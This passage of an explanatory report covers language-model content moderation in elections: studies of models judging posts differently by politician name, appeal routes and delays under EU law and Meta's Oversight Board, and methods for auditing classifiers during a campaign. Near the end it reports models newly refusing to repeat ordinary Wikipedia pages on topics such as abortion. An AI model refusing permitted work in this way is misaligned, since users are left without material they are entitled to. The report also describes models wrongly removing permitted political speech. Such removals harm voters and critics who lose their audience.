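More recent models still react to sources, though less uniformly. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of arguments about AI policy from 0 to 1. A national-security argument averaged 0.64 when the prompt credited it to College Republicans and 0.36 when it named CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.72 under College Republicans and 0.74 under CODEPINK. The model more likely marked the security argument down because CODEPINK would not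 be expected to make it, since a general bias against the group should have lowered both scores. Claude Sonnet 5 showed similar differences on some topics, while the older GPT-4o showed only small ones.

That tendency could matter when politicians criticise their own party. If a mayor from the governing party denounces the party's leader, the statement is surprising and newsworthy, and a model may rate it as implausible. Loi objects to letting doubts about who made an argument lower the score for the argument itself, but doesn't think that models should ignore sources, since who says something, and what they stand to lose by saying it, is often evidence.

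Before the election of 29 November, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1,075 political posts, shown with no author and then under each of three names: Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez; the main opposition leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo; and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox. The model reacted to each post while playing hundreds of invented citizens with different values.

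On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming the prime minister, Sánchez, lowered support by 0.10, the same as naming his main rival, Feijóo. Naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. These results may not carry over to moderation, because the model was playing a citizen rather than enforcing a rule, and it is a small model whose training data ends in mid-2024.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, ran a far larger test with 984 politicians and 16 downloadable models. They wrote sentences whose wording determined the correct label, such as one describing undisclosed business ties, and changed only the politician's name. The models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians and penalised right-wing ones, and larger models showed a stronger bias.

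The researchers did not compare politicians in office with those outside it, but the most extreme scores don't suggest that being in office helps. Three of the five best-treated politicians, Alexei Navalny, Caroline Lucas and Jeremy Corbyn, never served in a national government. Trump, who was president when the study appeared, had the worst score.

A shift in ratings doesn't always change a decision. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when its label named their own source instead of another, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. In moderation, a small shift would matter only for posts near the removal threshold. If a name adds 0.03 to a post's score and the threshold is 0.8, only posts that would otherwise score between 0.77 and 0.8 would be removed because of it. Satire and angry criticism are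 probably overrepresented in that range.

### Newcomers and protected accounts

A language model has more information about people who were already famous when its training ended. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) points out that models are unlikely to have information about promises parties make during a campaign unless they search the web. A moderation model with the same gap might treat a new candidate's real announcement as made up, but recognise a minister's policy.

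Yeste and colleagues' model correctly identified the three party leaders every time but never recognised any of three control names, two of which were invented Spanish ones. This shows a gap in the model's knowledge, but not how that gap affects moderation. Being known can also count against a politician, since the model was less favourable to a post when it was attributed to any of the leaders than when it was anonymous.

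After a change of power, the advantage may go to the new opposition, because an outdated model was trained on more text about the former ministers than about their successors.

Research on political bias tends to leave out newcomers, such as first-time candidates for a provincial assembly. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani et al., 2025) chose its politicians by how often the news mentioned them, and it acknowledges that figures prominent in Western media dominate its sample.

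Programmes that give important accounts special protection, such as Meta's cross-check, may add to the advantage of those in office. They could protect challengers equally well, but a platform can list ministers from a government website, while challengers have to become prominent or ask to be included. Adding every registered candidate on the day nominations close would remove most of this difference, though it would not help journalists or protest groups.

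Platforms also depend on governments for permission to operate, for contracts and for relief from fines and regulation. That gives them a motive to please whoever governs, and Meta's payments to Trump's causes are consistent with it. If this motive affects moderation, it may do so mainly through the people who write the rules, choose which errors to fix first and decide whether to resist official requests, so replacing the model would not remove its influence.

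### A bias that swapping names would miss

Language models could help incumbents even if they don't recognise any politicians. Governments have records to attack, so they usually attract more criticism than challengers. Suppose 10,000 permitted posts attack the governor and 4,000 attack the challenger, Reyes, and the model wrongly removes 3% of each group because it misclassifies anger as abuse. It would remove 300 posts attacking the governor and 120 attacking Reyes.

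Counterfactual pairs, which are identical except for the name, would not reveal this effect. Some people would not call it bias, since the rule and the error rate are the same for everyone. It still helps the governor, and the remedy is to make fewer mistakes about criticism in general.

This mechanism needs fewer assumptions than most of the others. Small classifiers have already flagged heated complaints about an administration's broken promises, and people rarely make such complaints about a party out of power. Two of Meta's mistaken removals also shielded officeholders. The *Dumb and Dumber* picture mocked a sitting vice-president, and the Iranian slogan attacked a supreme leader. But both were Oversight Board cases, which the Board chooses for their importance, so they can't show how common such errors are.

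### Mistakes that hurt governments

Being in office also exposes politicians to errors. They advertise heavily and their opponents report them in large numbers, both of which can trigger automated restrictions. Their names also appear in the training data next to the scandals of their time in office.

Lula's case shows that holding office does not reliably protect a politician from moderation mistakes, even when the company must obey the country's courts. Both cases also fit a partisan bias against the left, because Lula is on the left and No Kings opposes a right-wing president. A bias towards incumbents would explain the suspension in the United States but predict the opposite of what happened in Brazil. Two disputes are far too few to establish either pattern, and Meta attributes them to unrelated faults.

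Models can also direct voters away from a governing party. During Japan's lower house election in February 2026, five models recommended the small Japanese Communist Party to users with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to which sources the models could access. Those models were giving voting advice, but a moderator that searches the web to check claims could have the same problem. If a government's site blocks AI crawlers and an opposition party's site doesn't, the model will find mostly the opposition's material.

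### Plausible but unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured whether a language model moderating posts on a large platform favours incumbents. Experiments have shown that models can treat the same words differently depending on the name attached, and that some models are reluctant to criticise certain governments. Where the experiments allow a rough comparison between politicians in and out of office, as in Spain, they show no clear advantage for incumbents. Partisan and national patterns are much better documented.

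Incumbents' least speculative advantage is the government's power to report posts and order their removal, but this works largely through people and laws rather than models. Among the errors a model makes by itself, a general weakness at recognising legitimate criticism most plausibly favours incumbents. The next most plausible is a reluctance to contradict official sources, at least in models whose developers answer to an authoritarian government.

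Measuring the bias would require the rates of false removals and missed violations, for posts that support and posts that attack each side, in places where different parties govern. Missed violations matter as much because a platform could also help a minister by leaving the minister's false claims up. Outsiders can't measure the bias alone because only the platforms have the removed posts.

Elbouanani and colleagues have published their data, so a partial answer could come sooner if somebody sorted the 984 politicians by whether they held office when each model's training ended. Politicians who won or lost office between two versions of a model would be particularly informative, since their party and reputation usually change much less than their job.

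## Can an appeal repair a wrong removal before the vote?

Suppose a language model wrongly removes the nurse's post about the closed clinic a week before the local election. The nurse can ask the platform to reconsider and, if it refuses, may be able to go to an outside body or a court. Any of these appeals might get the post restored, but perhaps not until after the vote.

The table uses Meta's platforms and the European Union as the main example, because users there have the most routes.

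| Route | Who can appeal | Time limit for appealing | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own review | People whose posts or accounts it restricted; in the EU, also people who reported a post | At least six months in the EU | The platform | It reverses its decision |
| Oversight Board | Users with an active account and a final decision from Meta | 15 days | Board members, in the few cases they select | A ruling that binds Meta |
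| Certified dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe | Users in the EU | Six months for removals at Appeals Centre Europe | The body's own experts | A ruling that does not bind the platform |
| Electoral court, where one exists | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Judges | A binding order, possibly backed by fines |

### What the platform has to explain

If the nurse lives in the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the platform to provide a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (text published by the Council of the European Union) no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement must give the rule the platform applied, the facts it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. The platform must also provide a statement when it reduces a post's reach.

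Article 17 does not apply when an authority has formally ordered the removal. A separate article then requires the platform to tell the user about the order and how to challenge it. Appealing to the platform would be of little use, since its reviewers can't overturn the order.

The nurse has nothing specific to dispute if the notice says only "your post broke our misinformation rules." A user needs to know which sentence caused the removal, how the language model interpreted it and what evidence it relied on. If the notice says that the city's website describes a merger instead of a closure, the nurse can reply with the letter telling staff that the building would shut. A satirist who learns that the model mistook an invented quotation for a real one can point to the account's long record of jokes.

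A language model can easily explain its verdict on a post, whereas many older classifiers produce only a score. But that explanation may not give the real cause of the verdict. A platform should therefore restore the post if the stated reason is wrong, unless a reviewer finds another violation and gives the user a chance to answer that too.

### The platform's own review

Article 20 gives the nurse at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely" way and reverse mistakes "without undue delay", but the article sets no limit in hours or days. (Articles 20 and 21 mostly exempt small platforms.)

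Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule doesn't cover the original removal, which a model can still make alone. It also doesn't specify how much work the human must do. A reviewer who approves a model's recommendation every ten seconds might satisfy the wording but would correct few mistakes.

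Outside the EU, a platform may be free to let a second model decide the appeal. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose users appeal 1,000 wrongful removals. A second model that independently misjudges 5% of permitted posts would restore 950 of the posts. If it shares the first model's misreading in 60% of the cases and misjudges 5% of the rest, it would restore only 380. Running the same model again with the same prompt might restore hardly any.

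A model from another supplier is therefore better for a second opinion. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, agreed on only about a third of the cancer posts that at least one of them flagged. The second model should also receive information that the first one lacked. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta now lets users add context when they appeal hate speech removals, partly to protect satire. Forgers can add context too, so a reviewer has to check what users write.

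A platform could use the second model to sort appeals. The platform would provisionally restore posts that the model classifies as permitted, and people would then decide every complaint. This seems compatible with Article 20 as long as the provisional step doesn't become the final decision.

### The Oversight Board

The nurse can appeal to the Oversight Board only after Meta has made a final decision and issued a reference number, as Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* explains. Instagram users have 15 days from the decision to appeal. They also need an active account, according to the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so someone whose account Meta has disabled can't appeal this way. Meta also says the Board will be able to review groups, pages, events and advertisements only "in the future".

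These limits exclude some of the most damaging election mistakes, such as the suspension of a campaign's account. The Board has begun to look at account bans, though, and said in June that Meta's process raised "serious questions", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changed its mind after the Board selected them. Selection alone can therefore help a user almost as much as a ruling, because it prompts Meta to review the case again.

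Only two of the 65 decisions were expedited. The Board is obliged to treat a case as urgent only if Meta refers it, so the nurse can't demand a quick answer. Lawfare reported that the Board's original bylaws allowed 90 days for ordinary cases, with extensions, and 30 days for expedited ones. Even the 30-day limit would expire about three weeks after the nurse's election.

The Board is more useful for preventing future mistakes. Its ruling on the Iranian slogan came too late for many of the protesters whose posts Meta had removed, but it gave Meta a reason to leave up similar posts.

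### Dispute bodies in the EU

Article 21 lets the nurse take the dispute to any certified body without first finishing the platform's own process. The service must be free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. Both sides have to engage in good faith, but the ruling is not binding.

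Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Decisions took 65 days on average. They usually took between two weeks and three months, so even a two-week decision would come a week after the nurse's election.

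Appeals Centre Europe has probably become slower as demand has grown. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) put the average time at "a few weeks", but eligible disputes then increased ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026.

The Centre could examine the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. In the rest, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default.

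| Type of dispute | Decisions after examining the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

The overall figure is a poor guide to election disputes because about half of the examined cases concerned hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre sided with platforms much more often on misinformation, the category closest to false claims about voting. In that category, it upheld all 12 removals it could examine and 69% of 310 decisions to leave a post up.

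Even if a user wins an appeal, the platform may not carry out the ruling. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the Facebook and Instagram reversals it had responded to, and TikTok had carried out half of 20. More recently, three civil society groups obtained over 1,000 decisions about posts that platforms had left up. The Centre had ruled against the platforms in about two-thirds of these cases, but knew of only a handful of rulings that the platforms had carried out.

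### Electoral courts

An electoral court can act faster than the Board or a dispute body, and platforms have to obey its orders. In Brazil, Lula's campaign got an order for equal treatment five days after complaining, ten days before the runoff.

A presidential campaign has lawyers ready to file such a complaint, but the nurse probably doesn't. The DSA preserves users' right to go to court at any stage, but national law determines whether a judge will hear the case urgently. The Brazilian order was also easier to justify because it concerned two candidates' campaigns rather than one disputed post. Such an order can protect a candidate for the rest of a campaign, but it can't restore the audience already lost.

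### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform reverses 80. The overturn rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The proven error rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8% of all removals.

The true share of wrong removals could differ from both figures. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly and the 800 removals without an appeal were all correct, the true share would be 8%. If 40% of those 800 were also wrong, it would be 40%. People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which would make the overturn rate higher than the true share. But people with good cases may also not appeal, especially if the election is the next day.

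Some users have another reason not to appeal. Since early 2025, Meta has let users avoid a penalty for a first violation by completing an educational exercise. In three months, more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users opened the notice offering the exercise, and nearly 3 million began it. A user who did nothing wrong may reasonably choose a quick exercise that protects the account over an appeal that might fail, but the mistake then never appears in the appeal figures.

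Making appeals easier can also lower the overturn rate and raise the proven error rate without any change in accuracy. If the same 1,000 removals led to 500 appeals and 100 reversals, the overturn rate would halve to 20%, while the proven error rate would rise to 10%.

The Appeals Centre's overturn rate also depends on how default decisions are counted. The rate would be 88% instead of 59% if every default decision counted as a reversal, but a default decision shows only that the platform failed to send the content.

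Wrong removals can look very rare as a share of all posts, even when they are a much larger share of removals. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but its precision figures for the same quarter imply that roughly one removal in ten may have been a mistake. Both can be true because Meta removes only a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of items users post.

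### What a day's delay costs

Suppose the rate at which people view a post halves every six hours. The share of its total views still to come after *t* hours is then 2^(−*t*/6). If the platform removes the post at hour 2, when about 79% of its views are still to come, and restores it at hour 26, when only about 5% are, the post loses about 74% of its views.

This assumes that interest keeps fading at the same rate while the post is hidden, and that the platform gives it no extra promotion when it returns. The table uses the same assumptions for other delays, always with removal at hour 2.

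| Time until restoration | Share of total views lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% |
| 2 hours | 16% |
| 6 hours | 40% |
| 24 hours | 74% |
| 65 days | 79% |

For a post like this, cutting the wait from 65 days to one day preserves only five percentage points of the audience, while cutting it from one day to two hours preserves another 58. An outside body would have to be far faster to recover much of the audience. The most valuable improvement would be for the platform itself to correct wrong removals within the first few hours.

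Fast removal makes a mistake harder to repair. If a model removes a post as soon as it appears and the platform restores it a day later, the post loses 94% of the views it would have received.

Attention to some posts fades more slowly. If it halves every two days, as it might for a detailed video about a candidate's record, a post removed for 24 hours loses about 28% of its views. All views also count equally in these figures, although a voter who sees the post after polls close can no longer act on it.

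A platform could recover some of the loss by showing a restored post to people as if it were new. That would work better six weeks before the vote than on the last evening. If the model removed 1,000 versions of the nurse's complaint for the same mistaken reason, one successful appeal should also restore all of them.

### Faster remedies

In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, McSherry (2026) writes that perfect moderation would be "swiftly appealable", among other things. McSherry considers perfection impossible at this scale but thinks powerful platforms must still try to get reasonably close. Platforms could get closer by reviewing some posts before removing them, giving election appeals their own queue, or restoring posts while an appeal is pending.

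Review before removal protects honest posts completely until a person has looked at them, but it also leaves forgeries up longer. If attention halves every six hours, a forgery that stays up for six hours before review gets half the views it would ever get. That much exposure is acceptable for a disputed joke about a candidate but very harmful for a post giving a false polling place on election morning.

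An election queue would put appeals about candidates and voting ahead of routine disputes, but without enough reviewers it would develop its own backlog. Suppose 30 reviewers each take five minutes per appeal, so together they decide 360 an hour. If 500 appeals arrive every hour, 3,360 will be waiting after a day, and clearing them would take more than nine hours even if no new appeals arrived.

The order in which reviewers handle appeals also matters. Under the six-hour assumption, a two-hour-old post has 16 times as much of its audience still to reach as a 26-hour-old one. Handling the oldest appeals first would waste much of the reviewers' time on posts that few people will see again, even though it seems fair. Always handling the newest first would leave some people without an answer, so a platform might reserve part of the team for older cases.

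Restoring posts during an appeal avoids the wait. Suppose 40% of appeals deserve to succeed and a false removal does four times as much harm as a missed violation. The expected harm is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from keeping an appealed post down and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from restoring it, so restoring it is better.

But forgers would soon learn to appeal every removal. If only 10% of appeals then deserved to succeed, the average harm per post would be 0.4 if the posts stayed down and 0.9 if they were restored. A platform could limit automatic restoration to accounts with a good record and label the restored posts as disputed. In the last days before the vote, it should not automatically restore posts removed for giving false voting instructions, because a few hours online can do harm that a later decision can't undo.

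### Cross-check and the powerful

Meta's cross-check programme provides review before removal for a list of selected accounts. The Oversight Board's co-chairs thought it should have covered No Kings.

The case for such a list is that some mistakes affect far more people than others. Suspending an election authority's account on polling day could leave a whole city without updates, and no appeal would be fast enough to help. An hour a reviewer spends on that account may prevent more harm than an hour spent on an ordinary one.

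The main criticism of cross-check is that it protects powerful people. If the mayor is on the list and the nurse isn't, a model can remove the nurse's complaint immediately, while the mayor's misleading reply stays up until a person has read it. The mayor probably also has many more followers, so if the reply does break the rules, a delay in removing it would do more damage.

In its 2024 paper on elections, the Oversight Board recalled ordering Meta to remove a post in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened the political opposition with violence months before an election. The Board also asked Meta to have experts review potentially violating posts by heads of state quickly and consistently. A list that guaranteed careful but not necessarily fast review would meet only half of that request.

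Meta could answer much of the charge by publishing the criteria for the list, admitting challengers and civic groups on the same terms as ministers, and setting a time limit for each review. It could limit the reach of posts with false voting instructions while they await review. The human check would also have to cover suspensions by security filters. Meta says such a filter suspended No Kings, so a list that applied only to judgements about posts wouldn't have prevented the suspension.

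### Appealing because a forgery stayed up

Someone harmed by a forgery has to report it before there is a decision they can appeal. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a settlement in which Meta has agreed to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks. This will help if the forgery is illegal, but many deceptive videos break only the platform's rules, or no rule at all.

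Article 20 also gives people who submitted a notice the right to complain about the platform's decision, but few may understand how. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers Tumblr, lists 153 appeals, of which 144 were invalid because the person was not contesting an earlier decision. One of the nine valid appeals succeeded.

Appeals can be very slow. An AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar appeared on Facebook on 4 November 2025, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Over the next 20 days, 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the video up. The person who made that report appealed to the Board, which announced the case on 23 April 2026, 11 days after the election. In May the user who posted the video deleted it,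 and the Board had to drop the case.

The delay probably did little damage here. The video had more than 100,000 views, but nearly half of its roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, and Magyar's party won the election easily. A forgery about where to vote could have gone through the same process with much worse results.

The Scottish councillor whose reports went unreviewed waited even longer for a ruling. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) shows that the Board selected the case in May 2026 and decided it 119 days later, about ten months after the video appeared.

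Appeals Centre Europe also hears complaints about posts left up, but it excludes impersonation, so a candidate can't use it against an impostor account. In March 2026 it received a dispute about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to change a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

Local organisations can sometimes get a faster answer through Meta's Trusted Partner programme. Meta resolved 81% of cases from these partners within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while handling four times as much content. But about a fifth took longer, and five days is most of the last week of a campaign.

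Even a successful appeal may bring a label rather than a removal. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a user's appeal against the manipulated Duterte video. Meta had put the video in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it because there were too many posts. The Board agreed with leaving the video up but said it should have had a high-risk label.

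Late removal helps the victim of a forgery as little as late restoration helps the nurse. If attention halves every six hours, a forgery removed after 26 hours has already had 95% of the views it would have received if left up. Meta could help the victim more by showing a correction to the accounts that saw the video, since deleting it only prevents further views.

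## How can a classifier be audited during a campaign?

An auditor checks a classifier by comparing its verdicts with those of trained reviewers on the same posts. The method is the same for older trained classifiers and prompted language models. The main difficulties are choosing the posts fairly and finishing while corrections can still help. An audit of a November election that reports in January may improve the next campaign, but it comes too late to help a nurse whose complaint about a clinic was removed during this one.

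A workable schedule for a state or national election might look like this.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Ten weeks before the vote | Record the rule, policy prompt, model version and removal threshold |
| Nine weeks before | Draw samples of removed posts and of posts left up |
| Eight and seven weeks before | Trained, politically mixed reviewers set reference labels without seeing the verdicts |
| Six weeks before | Calculate both errors by party, office and language; correct faults and publish |
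| Every week from then on | Label a smaller fresh sample, correct and publish again |
| After any change of model or prompt | Run the labelled posts through the new version before it goes live |

Starting ten weeks ahead is in line with the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which recommend that platforms have their election measures working one to six months before the electoral period.

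### Fixing what is under test

An error rate applies only to one combination of rule, prompt, model and threshold. If the platform doesn't record that combination with every verdict, an auditor who finds 200 false removals can't tell whether last week's edit has already fixed the cause. Even a change of punctuation in the prompt counts as a new combination, because equally accurate prompts disagreed about individual items in the Spotify study. A platform that rents its model should ask for a version that the supplier won't update without notice.

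The record also has to show which system took each action. Removals by spam filters and security checks, and removals ordered by a court or government, should be counted separately from the language model's. If Meta's second explanation is right, the No Kings suspension was a false removal by a security filter, and counting it as a language model error would lead engineers to fix the wrong system.

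### Checking the posts left up

Auditors can estimate precision from a sample of removed posts, but not recall, because the missed violations are among the posts left up. A model that removed only ten blatant forgeries would look perfect in such a sample. In the test by Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's own system made no false removals but missed 88% of violations.

An auditor can group the posts that a platform left up by the model's score and sample each group separately. Sampling all of them at random would waste reviewers' time, since nearly all are permitted. For example, if a platform left up 1 million election posts, of which 990,000 scored low and 10,000 scored just below the removal threshold, the auditor would draw a separate sample from each group.

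| Group | Posts | Sample | Violations found | Estimated missed violations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | About 25 to 5,500 |
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | About 820 to 1,200 |

Multiplying the share of violations in each group's sample by the group's size, then adding the results, gives an estimate of 1,990 missed violations. Pooling the samples would give 101 violations in 2,000 posts, or about 5%, and wrongly imply that the platform had missed 50,000.

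The estimate of 1,000 near the threshold is fairly reliable, but the estimate of 990 among low-scoring posts is very uncertain because it depends on a single post. The estimated total would have been 1,000 if the sample had missed that post, and 2,980 if it had included one more like it. If the platform correctly removed 8,000 other violations, its estimated recall is about 80%, but given the uncertainty about the low-scoring posts alone, the true recall could be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

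The only real way to narrow the interval is to label more low-scoring posts. If reviewers checked 10,000 of them and found ten violations, the estimate would still be 990, but the interval would narrow to roughly 475 to 1,820. An auditor limited to 2,000 labels should use about nine in ten on the low-scoring group. That group also contains the violations the model most confidently misses, including any new kind of forgery it can't detect.

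Outsiders can also sample posts that were left up, though less well. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers labelled 500 posts per platform in each country, covering six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers sampled posts in proportion to their views, so a video with 1 million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Weighting by views suits elections because a forgery that nobody sees does little harm. An audit could usefully report both the share of posts and the share of views.

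About 25% of the weighted TikTok sample contained false or misleading claims, compared with about 1% on LinkedIn. The fact-checkers judged whether a post was misleading, and platforms' rules permit many misleading posts, so these figures don't measure how often platforms missed violations. The sample covered contentious subjects such as migration and the war in Ukraine, and the researchers found most of the posts by searching for keywords.

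### Reviewers who don't know the verdict

Reviewers who know that the platform removed a post may start looking for the reason. The auditor should therefore mix removed posts with posts left up in one queue and hide the verdict, the score and the model's explanation. Three people could judge each post separately, with supporters of the main parties and people of no party spread evenly across the panels. Only three of the 34 crowd workers in Wang and colleagues' study of American election posts were Republicans, and a losing campaign would quickly point out such an imbalance.

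People will still disagree about insults and jokes, so the results should show separately how the model did on posts where the panel was unanimous.

Each disputed recording needs two labels, one for the right verdict given the evidence available when the model decided and one for what people later learned. Leaving up a clip because nobody could yet show it was fake is a different mistake from leaving it up despite having a full recording of the meeting it supposedly came from. Voters may care mainly about the second label, but engineers need the first to know whether a better model would have helped.

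Somebody also has to record which side each post helps, whether its target holds office, and what language it is in. People outside the panel that judges rule violations would be better for this, so that the panel isn't thinking about who benefits.

### How many posts are enough?

Suppose the model wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts that criticise the governor's challenger, Ana Reyes, and 2% of those that criticise the governor. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's "power") while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of permitted posts needed on each side is about

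*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. If three reviewers spend a minute on each of 4,600 posts, the work takes 230 hours, which is about three working days for a dozen people.

The number of posts needed grows quickly as errors get rarer. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 permitted posts per side. Each subgroup also needs its own sample, because 2,300 English posts per side can't be used to estimate the error rate in Spanish. An auditor who wants to compare two parties, in and out of office, in three languages has 12 groups and needs about 27,600 posts, or 2,300 per group.

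An auditor with access to the removal records can make the same comparison by checking far fewer posts. Suppose each side wrote 100,000 posts and the platform removed 4,000 from each. False-removal rates of about 1% and 2% would then mean that roughly 25% of one side's removals were wrong and 50% of the other's. The auditor could detect that difference with the same power by checking only about 55 removals per side. Outsiders rarely have these records, so they have to check the larger number of posts or forgo the comparison.

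Auditors have no such shortcut for comparing missed violations. If reviewers find one violation in 1,000 low-scoring posts, dividing the sample by party leaves one side with a single case and the other with none. During a campaign, auditors can probably show a large difference in false removals, but they will often have to report that they can't tell whether the model misses more of one side's forgeries.

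### Swapping the names

Counterfactual pairs, which are posts identical except for the politician's name, isolate the model's reaction to the politician. A gap in error rates on real posts doesn't prove that the model reacts this way, because posts about the two sides also differ in tone and subject. In this example, the governor is named Peter Lund and, like Reyes, is fictional. One post reads "Lund is a coward who hides from nurses", and the other reads "Reyes is a coward who hides from nurses". The rule permits both. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 such pairs.

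| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model left both posts up | 940 |
| It removed both | 20 |
| It removed only the attack on Lund, the incumbent | 28 |
| It removed only the attack on Reyes, the challenger | 12 |

The model removed 4.8% of the attacks on Lund and 3.2% of those on Reyes. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, excludes the 960 pairs with matching verdicts, which show no difference in treatment. In the other 40 pairs, the model removed only the attack on Lund 28 times and only the attack on Reyes 12 times. If it treated the names alike, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time, so this is reasonably good evidence of a bias towards Lund, the incumbent.

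An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 48 removals in 1,000 with 32 in 1,000 would find that a gap this large occurs by chance nearly 7% of the time, and would wrongly report no clear difference by the usual 5% standard. The pairing makes the test more sensitive because both posts in a pair are equally rude.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 1,000 by changing a word or two in 20 sentences, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000. Names can also affect the result for reasons other than office, since "Reyes" may suggest an ethnicity and "Peter" a sex. If the politicians are invented, the auditor can tell the model in half the tests that Reyes is the governor and Lund the challenger, and swap their roles in the other half. If the advantage switches from one name to the other when the roles are swapped, the model is responding to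 office. With real politicians, the auditor needs to test many races in places where different parties govern.

Swapping names sometimes changes whether a claim is true. "Lund vetoed the hospital budget" may be correct, but Reyes has never had veto power, so a model may be right to treat the two posts differently. A swap can also change which rule applies. Meta's policy on manipulated imagery protects private adults but not public figures, and a first-time candidate for a town council may be hard to classify as either.

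Reviewers should label both posts in each pair, and the auditor should discard pairs whose labels differ. Opinions, insults and jokes usually pass this check. For factual claims, the auditor can give the model invented background in which both politicians did the same thing.

Pairs of forgeries can test for missed violations in the same way. No pair can show how much a general weakness at recognising criticism helps the governor.

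### Testing one ability at a time

HateCheck, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2021, tests moderation classifiers the way software engineers test programs, one function at a time. Its 29 functional tests include both hateful statements and harmless ones that resemble them, such as replies that quote a slur to condemn it. An election version could include the same kinds of cases.

| Ability | Test post | Correct verdict |
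|---|---|---|
| Catch a false instruction | "You can vote by text message this year" | Remove |
| See through odd spelling | "You can v0te by t3xt this year" | Remove |
| Allow a correction | "The notice about voting by text message is fake" | Leave up |
| Allow surprising but true news | "The library is no longer a polling place", when it isn't | Leave up |
| Allow a slogan | "Down with the governor!" | Leave up |

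A platform could run 50 versions of each post, in every language of the campaign, in minutes. If a model passes 49 of the 50 tests on false instructions but only 20 of the 50 on corrections, it handles corrections badly, which an average score would hide. The tests don't measure the platform's error rate, because whoever writes them chooses how many posts of each kind to include, and real users write corrections in far more varied ways.

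The model also has to be able to recall or look up the facts behind each verdict, because a model that gives the wrong registration deadline can hardly judge a post about it. A sensible first test would use questions like those in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which assessed six leading models on American voting procedures.

### Running the same posts again

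A language model can give different verdicts on the same post, and its supplier can change it without telling anyone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes in chatbots. Every two weeks it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, and records which pages they refuse. It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation service.

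In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages in the abortion category rose from zero to 20%, though OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion. But that 20% was only two pages, so the increase could reasonably have been due to chance.

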